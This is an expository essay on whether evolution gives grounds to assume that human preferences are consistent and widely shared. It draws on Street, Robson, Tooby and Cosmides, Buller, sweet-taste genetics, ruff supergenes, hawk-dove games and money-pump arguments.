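# Evolutionary grounds for assuming that human preferences are consistent and widely shared

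## How evolutionary history is used to argue for shared preferences

The evolutionary argument for shared preferences holds that humans want roughly the same basic things, above all to stay alive and avoid pain, because they descend from ancestors whose wants helped them leave descendants. In natural selection, when individuals differ in a trait, children tend to inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many descendants an individual leaves, the variant that leads to more descendants becomes more common over generations. Biologists call an individual's expected contribution of descendants to later generations its fitness. Fitness in this sense is not health or happiness, so a sick, unhappy parent of nine may well have had higher fitness than a healthy, happy person who wanted no children.

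A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. It can show in what people choose, what they feel, or what they judge best after reflection, and these can differ within one person. Someone can buy cigarettes, enjoy them and sincerely judge that it would be better to stop, so explaining the enjoyment does not by itself explain the judgement.

People draw two conclusions from evolutionary history and often conflate them. The first is that each person's preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water (a rule known as transitivity). The second is that people mostly want the same things. Neither follows from the other. One person may have perfectly consistent preferences that nobody shares, and a whole nation could share the same inconsistent ones, with everyone preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To support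 the first conclusion, one would have to show that people with inconsistent preferences left fewer descendants. The second takes more steps to support, because one has to show that the same preferences helped nearly everyone's ancestors reproduce and then spread to nearly everyone.

### Six judgements and their opposites

The philosopher Sharon Street gives a much-discussed version of the argument for shared preferences in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She wanted to challenge philosophers who think that truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, so she needed evidence that selection had shaped what people value. She listed six judgements that appear across cultures and periods, then wrote out the opposite of each.

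| Widespread judgement | Its opposite |
|---|---|
| If an act would promote one's survival, that is a reason for it | That is a reason against it |
| If an act would serve a relative's interests, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| People owe more help to their own children than to complete strangers | They owe more help to complete strangers |
| Good treatment from someone is a reason to treat that person well | It is a reason to do that person harm |
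| Altruism in a person is a reason for admiration, praise and reward | It is a reason for dislike, condemnation and punishment |
| Deliberate harm from someone is a reason to shun that person or seek punishment | It is a reason to seek that person's company and give a reward |

People could live by the values in the right-hand column without contradicting themselves, but they do not. Street's explanation is that a creature with such values would "run itself off cliffs, seek out its predators, and assail its offspring", and its values would disappear with it. This explains nearly everything about the judgement on survival. Explaining the judgements about family requires kin selection, the theory that a tendency to help relatives can spread because relatives carry many of the same genes. (Inclusive fitness is fitness with effects on relatives added in, weighted by how closely related they are.)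 Street turns to reciprocal altruism, the theory that helping benefits the helper when those who receive help later return it, to explain the judgements on returning kindness, rewarding altruists and shunning those who do harm.

She also draws support from other animals. Chimpanzees seem to feel some urge to help those who have shared food with them, groomed them or backed them in the group's hierarchy. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept the killers as mates. If humans had evolved more like lions, human ethics would presumably be rather different on that point.

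The contrast between the two columns is easy to explain, since selection would surely weed out creatures that treated mortal danger as a reason to do something. It does not follow that selection fixed how much survival weighs against comfort, honour or a child's prospects. Each entry on Street's list gives a reason that other reasons may outweigh, so two people could accept all six entries and still disagree about most hard choices.

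Street argues that if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes, certain philosophical conclusions follow. She calls these suppositions speculations, and she is sceptical of the details and trusts only the outline. She thinks the most important pitfall is assuming that every observable trait is an adaptation, meaning a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it.

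### The inference in four steps

Applied to the wish to stay alive, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Among human ancestors, those with a stronger tendency to protect their own lives left more descendants than those with a weaker one.
2. The difference was partly genetic, so that children tended to inherit it.
3. Over many generations the tendency spread until nearly everyone had it.
4. It still works in people today as it worked in those ancestors.

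The same four steps serve for any other preference, and a failure at any of them is enough to stop the conclusion.

Many preferences never affected reproduction. Liking blue more than green presumably never affected how many children anyone had, so natural selection could not act on it. Other things people want are too recent for natural selection to have adapted anyone to them, such as playing chess or finding a way through lower Manhattan, two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*. A preference may also have helped reproduction in some places and hurt it in others, in which case we can infer little from its average effect about what any given population came to prefer.

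Differences caused by upbringing or culture are not genetically inherited. Street concedes that this is probably true of differences over judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you", where genes explain little of the disagreement within a population. She thinks our ancestors did inherit something more basic, an unreflective pull of the kind that a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Selection shaped these pulls, which then influenced people's judgements, along with custom and reflection. The evolutionary argument therefore applies directly to feelings and only indirectly to considered judgements.

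Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences, not a measure of how far genes shape a trait. Genes build thumbs, but the heritability of having two thumbs is low because most adults who lack a thumb lost it in an accident. Likewise, a preference that selection has made universal may show hardly any heritability now, because few differences between people remain. High heritability today, if anything, suggests that people have not become alike in that respect.

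Selection can favour a trait without spreading it to everyone. Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. If a few bold individuals do well among the cautious, and a few cautious ones do well among the bold, both temperaments persist. Traits can also differ by sex and age, so biologists often allow for both when they call a trait species-typical, meaning that nearly every normally developed member of the species has it. The main argument that complex evolved traits do reach nearly everyone is based on how sexual reproduction affects traits that need many genes at once.

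The claim that a tendency still works as it once did has drawn the most public argument. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a set of adaptations, hold that the mind took shape mainly in the Pleistocene, roughly 1.8 million to 10,000 years ago, when people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Surroundings have changed a great deal since then, but on this view minds have not. Critics answer that 10,000 years is about 400 generations, which is enough for considerable change if selection is strong and the trait heritable enough, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This criticism may also weaken the case for shared preferences, because if human preferences did adapt to farming and cities, they may have done so differently in populations that took these up at different times.

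### Why selection produces wants for proxies

None of the four steps implies that people want fitness itself, and very few do. Men who cared only about fitness would be eager to donate to sperm banks. People want food, warmth, sex, company and the safety of their children, which are proxies for fitness because they correlated with it in the past.

People cannot observe fitness in time to act on it. If they ever learn which partner would have led to more great-grandchildren, they learn it long after the choice. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) illustrates this with a model in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two gambles without knowing the odds of either. Each outcome is a rate of consumption, which brings offspring at a certain rate. One type of individual judges the gambles by the number of children that result. Another judges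 them by how much it consumes, valuing each level of consumption by the number of offspring it usually produces. The second type does better because any one parent has too few children to learn from them which gamble is better.

Suppose a family raises three children on average in one valley and two and a half in the next. Luck often changes a family's number of children by more than that difference, so a couple who moved back and forth to compare how many children they raised in each valley would probably die before they knew which was better. But they eat every day, so after a season they would know which valley has more food. An inborn liking for plentiful food lets them benefit from the experience of thousands of earlier families.

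Robson compares this with Deep Blue, the chess computer. It could not follow a game to its end, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored each position by the pieces left and their placing. Records of many finished games can supply the weights for these scores. A player that tries to keep its queen does well without understanding why queens matter, as long as the rules stay the same. If the rules changed so that queens became a liability, the player would still guard its queen. Biologists call it mismatch when a proxy leads to poor results because the environment has changed.

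Robson says this simple model understates the complexity of real choices because it allows a great many repetitions. The chess comparison is meant to show that complexity. The model does answer one objection to the evolutionary argument, that selection could hardly work on information no individual has. Individuals don't need the information, because families who liked the wrong things left fewer descendants whether or not anyone kept track.

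### The case of sweetness

In the wild, sugar means calories, and sweet foods are rarely poisonous. That is how Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, explain why people in general like sweet things. (Antifreeze is an exception, and a man-made one: it is sweet, and it kills many dogs.)

Babies like sweet tastes before anyone can have taught them to. Newborns given a sucrose solution show more signs of pleasure in their faces than newborns given water or something bitter, according to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a review that connects the response with the natural sweetness of breast milk. The average preference is modest. *The sweet tooth of infancy*, a study of 319 French mothers and their babies, compared how much the babies drank of a sweet solution and of water, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The babies averaged 0.56 at three months and 0.58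 at six and twelve months. The standard deviation at three months was 0.12, so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about three babies in ten fell below 0.5. Some of that is surely noise from measuring a baby's appetite on a single occasion, but "babies like sweet things" still describes a tendency that some babies on some days do not fit.

Adults vary more in how much they like sweetness. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, analysed ratings by 1,435 British and Finnish twins who had each tasted a 20% sugar solution, about twice the strength of an ordinary cola. Some people like a solution more as it gets sweeter, some like moderate sweetness best, and some like it less as it gets sweeter. By the study's cut-offs, 24% of the Finns and 42% of the British were dislikers. The British twins were on average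 more than thirty years older and mostly women, so the gap may not be due to nationality. A single strong solution is also a crude test, since people who dislike sugar water often accept sweetness mixed with fat. Estimated heritability ranged from 30% to 48%. A liking for sweetness can therefore be typical of the species while people differ, partly for genetic reasons, in how much sweetness they like.

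Cats lost the liking for sweetness when it was no longer useful to them, since they eat meat, which contains hardly any sugar. The mammalian sweet receptor consists of two proteins, and Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that the gene for one of them is broken in cats. A stretch of 247 DNA letters is missing, and several "stop" signals beyond the gap would cut the protein short. All six house cats they tested had the same gap, as did a tiger and a cheetah. The researchers found no trace of the protein in cats' taste buds. Sweetness is the only taste cats have lost. They still taste amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and still avoid bitter things.

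Li and colleagues could not determine whether the gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats gave up plants. A wider comparison makes diet the more likely cause of the loss. Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, examined cats, dogs, seals, otters and their relatives, and counted eleven separate losses of the sweet receptor, all in animals that eat little sugar or swallow their food whole. All eleven species whose diet gives them a use for the receptor had kept it. Five others had kept it without any apparent use. Wolsan and Sato's explanation is that the receptor is lost slowly and that its proteins may have functions outside the mouth. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

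Humans have a working sweet receptor, but their surroundings have changed. Apart from honey, which people had to take from bees, highly concentrated sweetness entered the human diet only recently, and Reed and McDaniel report that cultures new to it were universally enthusiastic. The end of sugar rationing in Britain was something close to an experiment. Under rationing, adults ate about 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953, and *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* puts the later figure at around 80. In *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, Cirillo (2026) notes that household intake had already risen to about 63 grams before rationing ended in September, because the government had been loosening the rules since February. He therefore doubts studies that use the September date to measure how early sugar affects later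 disease, but his figures still support an appetite for sugar, since people ate more as the limits eased.

Governments now try to limit sugar intake because of tooth decay, type 2 diabetes and obesity, and Armitage and colleagues report that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom stay within the recommended amount. The old link between sweetness and doing well has weakened and, at present levels of supply, partly reversed. How strongly people like sweetness does not fully explain their sugar intake. In earlier work by the same group, people who liked sweetness most did not eat sweet products more often than others, and the twin data suggest that environment affects how much people eat more than genes do.

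So people can share a preference and still regret having it. Many people who reach for a second slice of cake feel and act on a desire that they reject on reflection. Street allows for this when she says that people can notice an evolved tendency in themselves, step back from it and fight it. A host can safely assume that most guests will enjoy cake, but the evolutionary history of the sweet receptor does not show whether pressing it on them does them a favour.

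### Telling adaptation from by-product and chance

Human fondness for sugar is very probably an adaptation. Fondness for saccharin is a by-product, a trait that came along with an adaptation but that selection did not favour for its own sake, since no ancestor ever tasted saccharin. Cats' indifference to sugar could have spread by chance, because once sugar stopped mattering to their reproduction, a broken copy of the gene did no harm. Every cat that Li and colleagues tested had the broken copy. A trait can thus be universal in a species without ever having helped a single member, so universality alone does not show that selection favoured it.

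John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who did much to found evolutionary psychology, proposed conditions for identifying a trait as an adaptation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trait must have many features that are improbably well suited to a problem ancestors faced, those features must be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and the trait must not be better explained as a by-product of another adaptation. The liking for sweetness comfortably meets these conditions. Humans have a receptor that detects sugars, newborns respond to sweetness with pleasure, and carnivore species whose diets make the receptor useless have lost it.

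Genes can provide a further check. Some mutations change the protein that a gene encodes, and others are silent. If changes to the protein don't affect survival or reproduction, the two kinds accumulate at about the same rate, after adjusting for how often each can arise. If the protein matters, selection removes most of the changes that alter it, and the ratio of altering to silent changes falls below one. *A Matter of Taste*, a review of taste genes in vertebrates, reports a ratio well below one for the sweet-receptor gene across the carnivores as a group. So selection has mostly preserved the gene, even though it has lost its function many times within this order of mammals.

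Hardly any of this evidence exists for the judgements on Street's list. She has the parallels with chimpanzees and the good fit between the judgements and what would have helped ancestors to reproduce, but no gene to inspect. The ancestral problem is also much harder to reconstruct, because social life leaves no fossils, whereas fruit and its calories are much the same now as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* adds that even the general capacity for moral judgement may be a by-product of intelligence, and that people may have reached particular judgements by thinking, much as they reach conclusions in physics, whether or not the capacity is a by-product. Its example is that people everywhere, from a very young age, distinguish between breaking a mere convention and harming someone. An evolved mechanism could explain this, or children everywhere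 may be bright enough to notice the difference.

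## Why complex evolved traits are found in nearly everyone

A single helpful gene can spread through a population on its own until nearly everyone has it. But the wish to stay alive can hardly come from one gene. Someone who runs from a fire has to see it, recognise the danger, feel afraid and move the right way, and many genes contribute to each of these abilities. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that a mechanism with so many parts can work reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it.

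Sexual reproduction is the proposed reason that nearly everyone shares complex evolved traits. An animal that clones itself passes on all its genes together, so each line of clones could in theory keep its own complex machinery. In a sexual species, each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. A mechanism that takes a hundred genes to build will fail or work badly in a child who receives only sixty of them. Parents can reliably pass on a working mechanism only if both have the full set. Since their descendants mix with the rest of the population generation after generation, the rest of the population must have the full set too.

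### A mechanism that needs ten genes

Suppose a mechanism needs ten genes to work, and having one of them makes a person neither more nor less likely to have the others. If half the population carries each gene, only 1 in 1,024 people has all ten (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times). If 99% of people carry each gene, about 90% have all ten.

| Share of people carrying each gene | Share with all 10 genes | Share with all 100 genes |
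|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | practically nobody |
| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The more genes a mechanism needs, the closer each of them has to come to being universal.

If half the population has each of the ten genes, a person who happens to have all ten is unlikely to pass on the full set. A child who is equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent, and whose other parent is a random member of the population, has a 75% chance of getting each gene and about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all ten. If later partners are also random, the chance falls to about 1 in 110 for a grandchild and 1 in 315 for a great-grandchild. However much the mechanism helped the first person, after a few generations hardly any descendants have it, so selection has little opportunity to favour it.

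The odds are better than this in real genetics. People have two copies of most genes, and one working copy is often enough. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and losing one part often weakens a mechanism without stopping it. But a mechanism that needs hundreds of genes would still rarely come together if many people lacked many of them.

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) restates the argument with six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, which come together in one person in a million. He also explains how a complex mechanism could arise. If gene B helps only those who have gene A, selection barely favours B until A is common. Once other genes depend on A, a change to A is likely to break something, so A tends to stay as it is. A commenter under the essay objected that B can spread while only a fifth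 of the population has A, as long as B does no harm to the rest, though selection for it is then only a fifth as strong. This is right, but it affects the order of events more than the outcome, since two genes that help each other will both tend to become universal. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky limits the argument to a single interbreeding species, so it gives no reason to expect minds made in other ways to resemble human ones.

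### Stomachs and thresholds

Tooby and Cosmides use a car engine to explain how people can differ while sharing the same complex machinery. An engine runs equally well with a red or black radiator hose, and a little better or worse if one part is slightly improved or worn. But if someone redesigns a single part, the engine stops unless other parts change to match. Mutation is random and almost never supplies several matching changes at once, so evolution mostly works by small changes to single parts. Human stomachs therefore vary in size, shape and acidity, but all have the same plan and connect to the same organs.

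Tooby and Cosmides expect minds to vary in the same way. Suppose everyone has a mechanism for aggression, and genes affect how much provocation triggers it. Some people will become aggressive more easily than others, and this difference will be heritable even though everyone has the mechanism. Likewise, one person may develop a phobia of snakes after an experience that leaves another unmoved, but both may have the same fear mechanism with different thresholds. These differences of degree can still be very large in practice, as between someone who dislikes snakes and someone who will not walk through long grass.

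They also expect people to differ least in whatever mattered most to their ancestors' reproduction. They note that people vary more in their preferences for hat colours, or their beliefs about gods and spirits, than in their desire to keep breathing, their attraction to sex or their desire to avoid pain. This is the part of their paper most relevant to shared preferences, but they offer it as an observation, without measurements, and it is not obvious how to compare variation in taste in hats with variation in aversion to pain. The liking for sweetness also fits the rule imperfectly. Sugar presumably mattered a good deal to human ancestors, yet people still differ considerably in how much they like it.

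### Why people are genetically so varied

If selection uses up genetic variation, the amount that remains needs explaining. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of it to disease. A species of parasite, which in their usage includes disease-causing microorganisms, may go through nearly a million generations during one host's lifetime and adapt to that host's proteins. It would be equally well adapted to a clone of the host, but a child with a new mixture of genes has different proteins, so the parasite has to adapt again. Parasites also adapt best to the most common proteins, so people with rare ones get sick less, and many versions of a gene persist.

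Tooby and Cosmides ask the reader to imagine three houses with the same layout, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The kitchen is in the same place in each, but termites that eat the wooden house cannot move into the brick one. They argue that human bodies likewise share a layout but differ in materials. Brains are made of these varied materials too, so people also differ in tastes, talents and temperaments. They regard these differences as by-products of the defence against parasites, and liken them to 10,000 microscopic lesions scattered at random through otherwise identical brains.

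The argument about ten genes needs only the fact that sex reshuffles genes, so one can accept it without accepting this account of disease. The account does fit how genetic variation is distributed among humans. By the figures Tooby and Cosmides cite, 85% of it lies within a tribe or nation, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between races. People catch diseases from their neighbours, so it helps to differ from them genetically. Whatever the cause, the figures make it unlikely that whole peoples want different things because they are different kinds of human being.

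Populations can still differ in single genes. Tooby and Cosmides cite the gene that lets adults digest milk, which spread in milk-drinking cultures, and the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria. They also doubt that the best threshold for anger is exactly the same everywhere, so on their account populations could have small inherited differences in temperament, although they think these would take a long time to build up.

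### One mechanism, different wants

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, the inherited mechanisms and the programmes that build them, from the resulting manifest psychology, which includes what the person feels, wants and does. They model this on the distinction in genetics between genes and visible traits, and claim that only innate psychology is universal. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, therefore treat differences between cultures as evidence about the shared mechanisms that helped produce them.

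Sexual jealousy is their longest example. They suppose that everyone has a mechanism, somewhat different in each sex, for noticing signs of infidelity and responding to them. Someone who never meets such signs may never feel jealous. A man who thinks his wife is more attractive than he is may become jealous on slight evidence, and her reassurances may not help. On their account, this would make sense if, among our ancestors, a gap in attractiveness predicted infidelity and reassurance did not predict fidelity. They call the mechanism hypothetical but think the evidence for it is strong.

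Childhood may also set a person's lifelong threshold for aggression. Tooby and Cosmides contrast a child born among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who can expect violent conflict for most of life, with one born among the San of southern Africa, who can expect relative peace. A mechanism that used early experience to predict which conditions a child would face could make the Yanomamö child quicker to fight and the San child milder, without any genetic difference between them. They suggest that this may be why abused children are disproportionately aggressive as adults.

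An explanation like this can fit almost anything, because a shared mechanism could produce similar behavior everywhere or different behavior in different surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides therefore require the differences to match their causes in a way that would have helped ancestors reproduce. Jealousy that rose with the actual risk of infidelity would support their account, while jealousy that varied independently of that risk would suggest noise, custom or some other mechanism.

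### Switch genes

Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, although their genes mix in every generation. A man has the genes for building a uterus and passes them on to his daughters. He is male because a single gene on the Y chromosome starts one programme of development rather than the other. This gene is SRY, which makes the embryo develop testes, as the philosopher David Buller writes in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*. Tooby and Cosmides misidentified it as the gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines which programme starts.

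A sexual species can therefore contain two very different designs, provided that nearly everyone carries the genes for both and something simple chooses between them. There could be two kinds of people with different wants in the same way. Tooby and Cosmides admit that they cannot rule this out, but they expect it to be rare because a gene fixes the choice at conception, before there is any information about the child's surroundings. A mechanism that responded to experience could make a person aggressive where others exploit the meek and peaceful where others punish aggression. In a 1994 reply that Buller recounts, however, the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that single genes could account for many other adaptive differences between people. Reasoning about recombination cannot settle the disagreement, since both sides agree that a single gene can survive it.

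### Genes that travel together

Some genes also escape the reshuffling. Males of the ruff, a wading bird, come in three types. Independents have showy, usually dark plumage and defend small courts where they display. Satellites are paler and display alongside them. Faeders look like females and do not court. McGrath (2023), in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*, explains that a supergene, a cluster of genes inherited together, determines which type a male becomes. Such clusters often lie in a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. The flipped stretch does not exchange genes with an unflipped one, so the cluster stays together.

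The ruff's flipped stretch of chromosome holds at most 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion Associated With Three Male Mating Morphs*. Birds with two flipped copies do not survive, so every Satellite and Faeder has one flipped copy and one ordinary one. When two carriers mate, about a quarter of their offspring should get two flipped copies and die. The flipped versions have lasted despite these deaths, which suggests that they bring some considerable advantage.

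Tooby and Cosmides knew that genes can be inherited together, but wrote that there was no evidence that as many as a hundred functional genes had ever formed one supergene in humans. The ruff's cluster is about that size, though most of its genes may have nothing to do with courtship. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (2025), linked the differences in male hormones between the three types to one gene in the cluster, HSD17B2, which was more active in the blood of low-testosterone males. If that gene causes most of the differences between the types, the ruff is closer to a case of switching than to one of many genes kept together. The white-throated sparrow of North America seems harder to reconcile with their argument. Its white-striped and tan-striped forms differ in behaviour as well as plumage, and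 *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds* reports that more than 1,000 genes differ strongly between them.

So the recombination argument describes a strong tendency, with exceptions on some chromosomes. These exceptions may have a drawback, because a cluster that exchanges no genes has trouble losing harmful mutations. The white-striped sparrow's cluster has accumulated many, although McGrath reports that the ruff's has surprisingly few.

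### When it pays to be rare

A switch or a linked cluster explains how two types can develop in one species, but not what keeps the better type from replacing the other. One explanation is frequency-dependent selection, usually illustrated with game theory. Suppose animals meet in pairs over food worth two extra offspring. Hawks fight until one is hurt, and the injured animal has six fewer offspring. Doves retreat from hawks and share with each other. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining two offspring or losing six, an average loss of two. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains two and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get one each.

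If one animal in ten is a hawk, hawks average 1.6 extra offspring and doves 0.9, so hawks become more common. If six in ten are hawks, hawks lose 0.4 on average and doves gain 0.4, so hawks become rarer. The population settles at one hawk in three, where both types do equally well. The animals would also do equally well if they were all genetically alike and each played hawk a third of the time. Frequency-dependent selection therefore does not by itself make individuals inherit different dispositions. Tooby and Cosmides think a better design would be for each individual to notice which role is scarce locally and take it up, as someone might open a bakery in a village full of farmers.

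Some species do have inherited types. Buller describes a marine crustacean, *Paracerceis sculpta*, whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard groups of females inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium males get in by imitating female courtship. All three have equal reproductive success. According to Buller, Wilson replied that no sexual species would contain such genetic types if the recombination argument were sound. But in 1990 Tooby and Cosmides had already made an exception for types controlled by a single-gene switch. The crustacean counts against their argument only if the three types depend on many genes that recombination can reshuffle, and Buller does not say how many genes are involved.

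An inherited type may also persist because its version of a chromosome benefits one sex at the expense of the other. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* reports that in captive ruffs, Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs than Independent females, and fewer of their young survived. The researchers inferred that Faeder males probably make up for this by doing better than the average male.

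### Heritable differences in personality

Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for treating a human personality type as an inherited strategy of this kind. Several traits must vary together, the combination must be one that would have made sense for an ancestor, and the type must do worse as it becomes more common. They imagine a case for extraversion, in which impulsive people need prudent ones to rescue them and prudent people need impulsive ones to talk them into worthwhile risks, but they reject it as too vague to count as evidence. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions.

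Tooby and Cosmides think most heritable differences in personality are noise or by-products of the defence against parasites. But people can also differ heritably because they have the same mechanism and different bodies. Suppose everyone has a rule to be aggressive when aggression is likely to work. People who inherit larger muscles will then be more aggressive, and a twin study will find that aggressiveness is heritable, although everyone has the same rule. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability. They cite a 1950s study in which 60% of juvenile delinquents had a muscular build and fewer than 5% a slender one, but they give no figures for other boys, so the comparison means little.

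A twin study alone therefore cannot show whether two people differ in how their minds work or only in what their minds respond to. This distinction may not matter much to someone trying to guess what another person wants. For example, an aggressive neighbour is just as hard to live with whether the aggression comes from a low threshold for anger or from a mind responding to the body's large muscles.

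### Buller's criticism of a universal human nature

Buller doubts that a universal human nature exists in the sense Tooby and Cosmides intend. One of his objections is that they treat differences of degree as unimportant to selection. The difference between the sexes itself began as a difference of degree in the size of sex cells. Large cells stored more food and small ones swam better, so selection favoured both extremes over the middle. Selection could in principle also act on an inherited difference in boldness or patience, and preserve it. This is a good reason not to dismiss all such differences as noise, but it is not evidence that selection preserved any particular one.

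Buller also criticises an argument from anatomy. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that any page of the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world, and they expected descriptions of the mind to apply just as widely. Buller replies that two eyes and a stomach are features of vertebrates in general and are vastly older than humanity. Their universality is therefore poor evidence about psychological mechanisms that evolved only in humans, and people might still differ in the finer detail of their brains. The comparison with stomachs suits an aversion to injury fairly well, because that aversion is also found in other animals and is probably very old. It gives much less support to the claim that people share a particular sense of fairness.

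Buller also argues that the adaptation people share is the brain's capacity to specialise in response to its surroundings, together with a few biases present at birth. Genes help to produce many connections in the brain, and experience determines which survive. Newborns, for example, attend to three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth as readily as to a face, and adult face recognition develops gradually from this bias. If Buller is right, adults everywhere may still develop similar mechanisms, but partly because they grow up among similar things, and a child raised in very different surroundings might develop different ones.

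Finally, he questions the word "nature". Universal traits can disappear, and some became universal by chance, as the cat's broken sweet receptor may have. He argues that nothing in evolutionary theory makes adaptations more central to a species than other traits, or makes people without them abnormal. Tooby and Cosmides could drop the phrase "human nature" without changing their argument about genes, and would lose only the suggestion that someone with an unusual preference falls short of a standard.

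### From a shared mechanism to a shared want

None of these objections gives much reason to think that many people lack a complex mechanism that most others have, apart from differences of sex and age. But people with the same mechanism can still want different things. Nearly everyone can feel fear, for example, though people differ in how easily they become afraid and in what they learn to fear. To infer that a stranger shares a particular want, one also has to assume that the stranger's thresholds are roughly like one's own and that similar surroundings have shaped the stranger's desires.

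The assumptions that preferences are consistent and widely shared are usually safe for the dislike of falling from a height, because everyone grows up with gravity and very few people are indifferent to a long drop. They are much less safe for ambition. If people share a mechanism for seeking the respect of those around them, it could lead one person to want a large herd of cattle and another to want a professorship, and neither might see any appeal in the other's goal.

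## Does selection produce consistent choices?

Even if people share the same evolved mechanisms, any one person's choices may still be inconsistent. Economists judge consistency mainly by two rules. One is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The other is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option never reverses a preference between the first two. For example, a diner who chooses chicken over fish may switch to steak on learning that it is available, but should not switch to fish.

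People break the second rule fairly easily. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, describe buyers who prefer a $150 television to a $200 one but pick the $200 one when a $500 one is also offered. They also cite an experiment in which wild hummingbirds preferred the flower with less variable nectar when offered two kinds, but the one with the middle level of variation when offered three. People and animals rarely choose the same thing every time, so researchers often use a version of the rule called regularity, under which adding an option must not increase the percentage of choices going to any existing option.

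Anyone who gives each option a fixed score and always chooses the one with the highest score obeys both rules. Economists call the score utility, and a rule that assigns a score to every option is a utility function. The score only has to rank the options and need not be a feeling. The question is whether selection would have given animals anything like such a score.

### The money pump

Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. She has a cup of tea. A trader offers her cocoa for the tea and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers cocoa. She then pays a penny to swap the cocoa for coffee, and another to swap the coffee for tea. She ends with the tea she started with, three pence poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

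An animal with cyclic preferences could lose energy, much as a person with them could lose money. If it prefers the stream to the bush, the bush to the meadow and the meadow to the stream, it could walk in circles all day and burn calories on every trip. A rival with similar tastes but no cycle would settle in one place, eat more and probably raise more young. So it seems that selection should have removed cyclic preferences long ago.

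This argument works only if the animal goes round the cycle repeatedly and loses something by doing so. Ann would probably notice the trader's game after one round. If an animal hardly ever meets all three options, the cycle does it almost no harm, so selection against it is weak. The money pump is therefore a good reason to expect consistency in choices that ancestors made often, but a much weaker reason to expect it among options they rarely or never met together.

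### Scores and fixed instructions

Robson also argues that we should expect something like a utility function because it can handle many options with few resources. He compares two designs for an animal that meets foods in pairs and must pick the better one. One design stores a separate instruction for every pair. With N foods there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if each instruction takes d units of resources, the design needs dN(N − 1)/2 units in total. The other design stores one score per food, which takes c units each, and needs a fixed C units for the machinery that compares scores, for a total of C + cN.

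Suppose c and d are both 1 and C is 200. With ten foods, the instructions total 45 and the scores 210. The scores have the lower total once there are 22 foods, and with 100 foods they total 300, against 4,950 for the instructions. Scores also make a new food easier to handle, because an animal that already knows 100 foods needs only one new score but would need 100 new instructions.

Scores are useful only to an animal that can find out what each option yields. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places without knowing how often each yielded food. The birds gave up some food early on to learn about both places, and came within 5% of the best possible result. He likens this arrangement to an employer who rewards results and leaves the actions to the worker, which works better than prescribing every action when the employer cannot foresee the situations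 the worker will meet.

Even a good scoring system will make mistakes. In another of Robson's models, an animal can tell only whether each option is above or below a dividing line, and picks at random when both are on the same side. The best dividing line is the median, which leaves the animal wrong a quarter of the time. With nine well-placed lines it would be wrong 5% of the time. Finer discrimination presumably requires more resources, so some error may persist under selection, mostly between options of similar value. Robson also cites recordings from monkeys in which many neurons became more active for the better of two rewards, whichever two the experimenters offered. A brain that scores options relative to what is available can judge small differences well, but its scores are not fixed as the two rules require.

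In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen criticises Robson's method rather than his arithmetic. Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced problems like the ones he models, or that they competed with creatures that followed fixed instructions. In his main model, the animal tries two gambles in turn and keeps a running total of the difference between them, which requires a good memory. Vromen suggests a simpler rule, which is to repeat a choice if it was satisfying enough and otherwise switch. An animal following this rule might switch back and forth forever, even if it scored outcomes correctly. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of memory and reasoning more than the advantage of having preferences, which is awkward for Robson because he thinks preferences evolved first.

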